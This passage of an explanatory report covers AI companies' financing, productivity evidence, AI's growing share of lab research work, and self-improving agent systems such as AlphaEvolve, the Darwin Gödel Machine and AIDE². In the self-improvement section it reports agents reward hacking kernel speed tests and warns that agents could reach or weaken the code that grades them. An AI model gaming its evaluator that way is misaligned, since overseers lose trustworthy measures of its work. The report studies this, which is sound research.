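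Financing is circular when a company's supplier is also its investor. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, even though no outside customer has paid for any AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud services. Anthropic also has large revenue from customers, so only part of its money comes from circular financing.

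Money from circular deals still buys real chips, which laboratories can use to make better models. But sales within those deals are weak evidence of what customers want. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, makes this point in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) and adds that current valuations depend on very ambitious expectations of earnings.

Because the companies are linked, bad news at one laboratory can also hurt its suppliers. On the day of the report about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and CoreWeave's, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to OpenAI.

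In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (January 2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate but thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. The slowdown at OpenAI is a reason to take that condition seriously.

### Small gains in the wider economy

Customers will eventually stop paying more for AI unless it makes them more productive, and economists have found little sign of productivity gains so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock-market boom. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any productivity gained from using it. Furman thinks a small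 gain in productivity has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They attribute the recent pickup in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which could explain AI's small effect on productivity and would leave AI laboratories plenty of potential customers. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average they expected a productivity gain of only 1.4 percent over the next three.

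Small productivity gains do not yet hold back the laboratories, because their revenue is still small relative to the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined run rate of about $131 billion, equal to 0.4 percent of American GDP. If it tripled every year, it would exceed 10 percent of today's GDP in three years. That revenue would come from customers around the world, but they could hardly pay that much without productivity gains far larger than any economist has measured so far. The money loop can therefore run at its recent speed for a year or two on new customers and investors' hopes, but not for much longer unless AI changes the wider economy.

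### If the money stops

If better models stopped bringing in more money, only the inner loop would remain. Progress would then speed up or fade depending on whether that loop could sustain itself on the existing chips.

A sudden loss of funding would do more damage than an end to growth. OpenAI would have to cut costs, and it could reduce experiments more easily than the computing power that serves paying customers. Anthropic could roughly cover its current costs, but its commitments would leave less money for research. The chips would still exist, though, and the cost of renting them would probably fall, so a laboratory with spare cash could run more experiments for the same money.

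Furman's simulation suggests that the American economy would stay well short of a recession if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, although he stresses that this comes from a single model.

If investors lost confidence, the supply of chips would respond slowly. Companies have already ordered capacity for delivery as late as 2031, so laboratories could keep gaining computing power for years, as long as their suppliers could still borrow enough to finish building.

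## The work AI already does in building its successors

The strength of the inner loop depends on how much of the AI research can be done by AI systems. In May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the new code in Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. AI now does part of the work at every stage of making a model, from writing the training code to grading the result, but it is much more reliable at some tasks than others.

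### Writing and reviewing code

Anthropic got its figure by counting the lines of code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase and working out which ones Claude had written. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated by other software. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code are counted too.

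OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also says AI writes 80 percent of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. He says that in December 2025 models went from being able to do about 20 percent of typical engineering tasks to about 80 percent. The Next Web adds that much research casts doubt on companies' own figures for AI coding.

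AI's share of the code can be larger than its share of the work, because an engineer who decides what to build, explains it to Claude and checks the result has done much of the job without writing any code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude does what the engineer wanted. A second Claude model judges real coding sessions and counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. On open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Engineers bring different problems each month, so if they gave Claude harder ones as it improved, the figures understate its progress.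 But a judge from the same family of models may overlook some of Claude's mistakes.

Claude reviews code as well as writing it, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Very good engineers had missed these bugs. The reviewer may do less well on new code, because Claude now writes most of it and may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes.

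### Speeding up training code and chip programs

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the original code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the same original code about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

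Anthropic can't train its frontier models 52 times faster as a result. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already heavily optimized the code for large runs. If chips already run at 25 percent of their peak speed, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, even perfect code could do the same arithmetic only four times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, because they all face the same task. Smaller gains on real training code still matter, since making code run 10 percent faster has the same effect as adding 10 percent more chips.

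Much of the computing in a training run happens in kernels, short low-level programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error, has worked on matrix multiplication kernels, circuit design and job scheduling in data centres, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025).

The evidence from OpenAI on low-level programming is mixed. Brockman describes an engineer who used to be unable to get AI to do such work but now gives a model a design document and has it build the system and measure its performance. This may not be typical. OpenAI estimates that from August to mid-October 2026, its agents succeeded without human help at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models and serve them to users. The estimate is from a November report summarised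 in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

### Watching and repairing training runs

OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs for problems, succeeding without help 79 percent of the time over the same period. Monitoring is valuable because an unnoticed problem in a large run can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

AI can also find the cause of a fault. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two or three days.

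One success like this doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, but researchers' habits suggest that such help has become common. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that attendance has fallen this year and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions to one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other channel where people answer those questions instead. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't rely on an AI judge.

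### Producing and grading training data

A model can produce training data for its successor or for its own next round of training. In a simple version, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the correct solutions. In self-play, the model makes up the problems too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that this kind of training works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where it can't.

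For other tasks, a laboratory can have a model grade the attempts, often against a written list of criteria. Training can then reinforce the grader's mistakes. If the grader scores confident answers above correct ones, the next model will learn to sound more confident. Chen and colleagues describe feedback loops that reinforce their own errors in this way, and others in which training models on their own output makes that output less varied.

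Language models can help with the rest of the training process too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists recent systems that choose text for pretraining, build practice environments or improve the pretraining procedure. The frontier laboratories publish less about data than about code, so it is harder to tell how much they rely on such systems.

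### Running experiments and testing the result

OpenAI sorted the text that its agents produced between January and August 2026 by the type of research work it was for. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more text of every type, with especially notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. The average researcher who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since records began in January 2025. However, the company had much more computing power by then, so agents don't account for all of that increase.

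The November report gives success rates for research tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would need:

| Length of task for a person | Done without human help, March 2026 | Done without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. Time horizons are measured on test tasks with clear goals, while real research tasks are often vaguer, which may make the October rates look low next to the twelve-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher may also step in because they have changed their mind about what they want, even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

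The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding by AI suggests that the use of these agents has grown very quickly. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which would come to $600,000 a year at October's rate over 250 working days. But spending can grow faster than useful work, for example if researchers switch to more expensive models.

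AI also helps test the result. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had completed their tasks, and Anthropic similarly used a Claude judge. Errors by these graders would distort the companies' estimates of how much research AI can do. Agents at Anthropic have also carried out a whole research project, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

### What people still do

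OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. It says its staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. This fits the company's description of who makes the decisions, but it alone doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for it might take thousands of lines.

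People also correct agents during tasks. In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. People still have to check what AI produces, too, and at Anthropic human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

### Systems that rewrite part of themselves

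In some experimental systems, AI runs the whole cycle of proposing a change, running it, scoring it and keeping the best result. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is one of the best known. It works as follows, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026):

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version.
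2. The system picks programs from its database and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. It adds the best working programs to the database and returns to step 2. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

This method can produce new mathematics. AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply matrices of 54 different sizes with fewer multiplications. It matched the best known result for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it needed 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method and 64 for the schoolbook method.

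Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the AI agent making the changes. An agent here is a language model plus its harness, the code that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

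The system started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studied the records of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

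After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language models inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from other changes, such as better editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent wrote every change. It did worse, which suggests that as agents got better at programming, they also got better at improving agents. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse too. Some changes that brought no immediate gain apparently led to better ones later.

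In September 2026, the company Weco AI published AIDE², which improves agents that do AI research. Srikanth and colleagues explain that it has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code until the money runs out, then submits one version, which the system grades on data the agent has never seen. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of all the research agents and rewrites the best one. The system keeps the rewrite only if it gets a higher average grade across the tasks. Since every version has the same budget, none can win just by using more computing power.

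Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Of two other runs, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four. The final agent from the eight-day run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. One of them involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the original set.

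The first research agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, and its prompts grew longer as the search went on. The final agent switched between five strategies and worked from short summaries, which made its typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Another change, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never affected its choice in the outside tests.

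The engineers' agent wrote all the rewrites in that run, so the improved agents never had to improve themselves. To see whether they could, Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each led three runs of 50 steps. Their average final grades were almost equal, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The experiment shows that AI can improve a research agent, but not yet that the improved agent speeds up the next round.

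### Why a fixed score limits these systems

A system of this kind can improve only what its scoring rule rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved 20 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, which left plenty of room to improve. Today's best models solve nearly all of the solvable problems, so the test would no longer separate good changes from bad ones. People would have to supply a harder test before the system could make further progress.

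A score can also rise without any real improvement. Srikanth and colleagues showed this when they asked their agents to speed up kernels. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to check whether the gain survived. They counted a case as reward hacking if the agent improved the measured score without a matching improvement in training. The first agent did this in 55 percent of cases, the final agent in 32 percent and the engineers' agent in 39 percent. The final agent's lower rate is encouraging because the grade that guided the rewrites did not include this test. But there were only 38 cases, so the final agent reward hacked in just three fewer than the engineers' agent.

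People can reduce the problem by checking results that the system isn't trying to improve. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They first ran it briefly, then looked at separate measures and worked out why those lagged behind the score. They fixed the problems before starting a longer run, so people had to keep repairing the test even though the search was automatic.

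Some of the gain may also be due to luck. The seven rewrites that AIDE² kept raised the grade by only about 0.01 each on average, and an agent's grade varies from one run to the next. With 99 attempts, some rewrites might score higher by chance, and the system would then build on them. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because results on outside benchmarks were also good.

These limits are common. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent relied on a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or a numerical score. Such targets make it easy to run the loop many times, but they restrict what it can improve. In almost all the systems, the procedure for making improvements was a fixed program, so it did not improve as the system did.

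Some newer systems relax the second restriction. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), still follows a set procedure but judges an agent partly by its whole line of descendants. This could help it find agents that are good at producing improvements even if their own scores are low.

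Letting a system change its own scoring rule is riskier, because it could raise its score by making the test easier. On one task in AIDE², a single failed test case crashed the scoring script and made all the other cases fail too. The final agent included a small patch that fixed the problem. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that an agent that can edit code may be able to reach the code that grades it.

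### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues use the scoring rule to separate two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended improvement, it also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, with no fixed external standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrite an agent's code, but they are bounded in this sense because the tests and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed.

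The survey also sorts papers by what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 393 | Revising an answer, or editing the agent's tools and memory |
| The model, through training | 340 | Learning from solutions the model wrote itself |
| The evaluator | 318 | Building better judges, checkers and grading criteria |
| AI research | 139 | Running experiments or discovering algorithms |

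The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Nearly all the work in the survey is bounded. In most of it, an automatic signal guides the improvements while people check the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Very few systems run without human review, and fewer still can rewrite their own definition of what counts as an improvement.

Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best with strong evaluators. Evaluators range from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest. Earlier research found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Most recent systems therefore get feedback from outside the model, for example by running code or looking up facts.

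The survey may misrepresent the most advanced work because it covers only what laboratories had published. A frontier company might have a more open-ended system that it hasn't described. The classification was also rough, since one person did all of it with the help of keyword rules, but a few misclassified papers wouldn't explain such a strong preference for bounded methods.

Better evaluators would let AI take over more of the work that people still do, but perhaps not all of it. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into checking whether an idea worked and choosing which ideas are worth testing. A stronger evaluator helps only with the checking, because someone has to decide what to evaluate before an evaluator can score it.

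## How much faster AI makes a researcher

AI speeds up only part of a researcher's work, because people still choose the problems, correct the agents and check the results. Suppose coding fills half of an eight-hour day and AI makes it 10 times faster. The coding then takes 24 minutes and the other work still takes four hours, so the researcher finishes about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would finish only twice as fast, because the other four hours of work would remain.

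In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This assumes the researcher keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but people tend to do more of a task once it becomes quicker.

### When people change what they do

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the person's current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more the person's work is worth with AI.

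METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer keeps working eight hours and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on the new tasks is 1.5. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value if the number of documents stays the same.

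The table gives the results for METR's two cases and adds a tenfold speed-up.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

Value can therefore more than double even though AI speeds up only half the work. How much it rises depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *ε*, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two kinds of work when their relative cost changes by 1 percent. Cunningham (2025) gives the overall gain as

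((1 − s) + s × k^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

If *ε* is zero, people always do the two kinds of work in the same proportions, and the formula gives the original 1.8 for a tenfold speed-up on half the work. It gives 2.3 if *ε* is 0.5, 3.2 as *ε* approaches 1, and 5.5 if *ε* is 2. Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are large.

The time AI saves on new tasks can greatly overstate how much it raises productivity. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken him months, but he had never thought them worth that much time, so his productivity rose far less than the time savings suggest.

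Companies also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says this work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

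Uplift in value should fall between the other two measures if people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. METR's experiments suggest people can be badly wrong about where it helps.

### Two trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 programmers. The programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

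The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Their uplift was therefore 0.84 times their normal speed, though they believed it was 1.25 times. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

Because the programmers described each task before the coin flip, Cadillac tasks could not distort the comparison. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes they examined. Many of the five were specific to this kind of project, so AI may well have helped other programmers at the time. For judging later evidence, the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters more than the slowdown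 itself, because much of that evidence relies on people's own estimates.

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part, and AI now cut their time by 18 percent, an uplift of about 1.2. It cut the time of the 47 new developers by 4 percent. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

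The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble estimating how long each task had taken.

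METR considers the result a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence of how much the gain had grown. It is redesigning the study, but the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the hardest to include, and this problem will get worse as AI improves.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was to ask how many copies of the respondent, without access to AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

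The median answers to METR's value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median answer about speed was 3. We would expect the speed answers to be higher if people use AI for many extra tasks of lower value.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the 1.25 that programmers in the first trial estimated at about the same time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so we can't assume the 2026 answers are off by the same amount, but they may well be too high.

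METR gives other reasons to doubt the estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so those with unusual views on AI may be overrepresented.

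The median respondent would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a substantial gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

### An upper bound from transcripts

Agents leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can estimate time savings without relying on people's memories. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

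The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a summary of each session and estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output by hand. It ignores failed and abandoned work.
2. The time the person actually spent is the number of ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.
3. The first time divided by the second gives the time savings factor.

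The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and about 1.5.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift because they include "Cadillac tasks", which are tasks people wouldn't have done without AI. For one staff member, these tasks made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours in a small sample. The model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's on the 34 transcripts METR used to compare them.

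Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours with Claude Code at a fourfold speed-up and four hours in meetings, that day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5 on new tasks. If coding had filled half the day before AI, the same speed-up would give an uplift of only 1.6 on old tasks.

### Anthropic's code and staff survey

None of these studies measured researchers at a frontier company. Anthropic has published two figures about its own staff. One is the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The amount merged per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026.

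Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality, though the company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. Many of its staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

The other figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate their gains from AI.

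Anthropic's experience with larger claims supports this caution. Its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company investigated, it found the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

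### Kwa's case for more than double

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that the eightfold rise in code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, even if AI helps them with nothing but code. His simplest formula is

U = M^b

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the growth in code output and *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

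The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is only roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. The cube root of 8 is 2, so if the share was less than a third, the formula gives an uplift below 2.

The elasticity of substitution between code and other work matters much less. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding as it gets faster. AI must then have made coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in so little time, and researchers gain many free hours for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they will code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the increase. Kwa's estimates of uplift are similar in both cases:

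| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The title of Kwa's note refers to a coincidence behind this result. When the elasticity is close to 1, raising it by a small amount changes the logarithm of the uplift by that amount times

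b(1 − b) × (½(ln M)² − ln M)

This is zero when *M* equals *e*², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be very close.

Kwa concludes that the elasticity in this model can't be zero, which would mean that researchers always need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they did, they could at most double their useful code, even if writing it took no time. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note pointed out that one could equally conclude that Anthropic's staff now write more code than their research needs.

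Kwa's conclusion holds only if researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He calls this assumption somewhat dubious, since coding with AI may just have become more fun. He also assumes a constant elasticity, despite the large changes in speed.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa considers several reasons why new lines of code might be worth less on average than old ones. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much comparable code. With the adjustment for low-stakes code as well, uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

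Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and 5.8 times in early 2026. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the rise from 2.5 to 5.8, because he thinks the later models were not much wordier than the earlier ones. His central estimate is an uplift of 2.5, and any help with work other than coding would raise it.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

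The LessWrong commenter who questioned Kwa's reasoning about proportions also suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Such code can be valuable to Anthropic, but it adds little to research.

### Redwood Research's doubts about fourfold

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputes the staff survey. It points out that "4x" could mean several things. On the most demanding reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research thinks this is very unlikely. It guesses, with low confidence, that AI is as useful as making everyone 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

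A fourfold answer could also mean that employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. That is uplift on new tasks, which can be high even if the gain in value is modest. Anthropic's question is about projects people would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude most Cadillac projects. But it may still include extra tasks within a project, such as an elaborate chart that nobody would have made by hand.

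A LessWrong commenter on Redwood Research's post compared the result with Anthropic's earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 people reported gains from 1.3-fold to eightfold, averaging about 2.5. The later figure suggests that Mythos Preview helped more, but 16 answers are too few to tell how much more.

Anthropic said that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. That doesn't settle the dispute over how much faster AI makes a researcher, because a laboratory's pace also depends on computing power.

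Kwa's simple model shows what each side has to assume. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a fourfold uplift requires that the extra code be as useful as the old code and that AI also double their output of everything else. On the same assumption, Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 requires that useful code has grown only about 2.4-fold and that AI has not increased their other output. About 70 percent of the code that Anthropic now merges would then have to be padding or nearly worthless to research. The 1.55 figure could also hold with all the code being useful, if researchers had spent only about a fifth of their time coding before AI.

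Anthropic could check these assumptions. It could measure how its researchers divide their time, which Kwa says would narrow down the elasticity. A LessWrong commenter also suggested having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, to see how much wordier the AI code is.

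## Whether AI can do research on its own

A laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast with AI still needs them. To replace them, AI would have to choose what to investigate and judge what the results mean, as well as run the experiments. Suppose someone asks a colleague to train a small model at three settings and report which gives the fewest errors. The work takes skill, but the request specifies what to vary, what to measure and what counts as an answer. If the question is instead why the model is bad at arithmetic, the colleague has to decide what to test, when the evidence is good enough and when to give up on an approach.

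Most tests of AI researchers fall between these two cases. So far, agents have done worse when people left more of these decisions to them.

### A set problem with a clear score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

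(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

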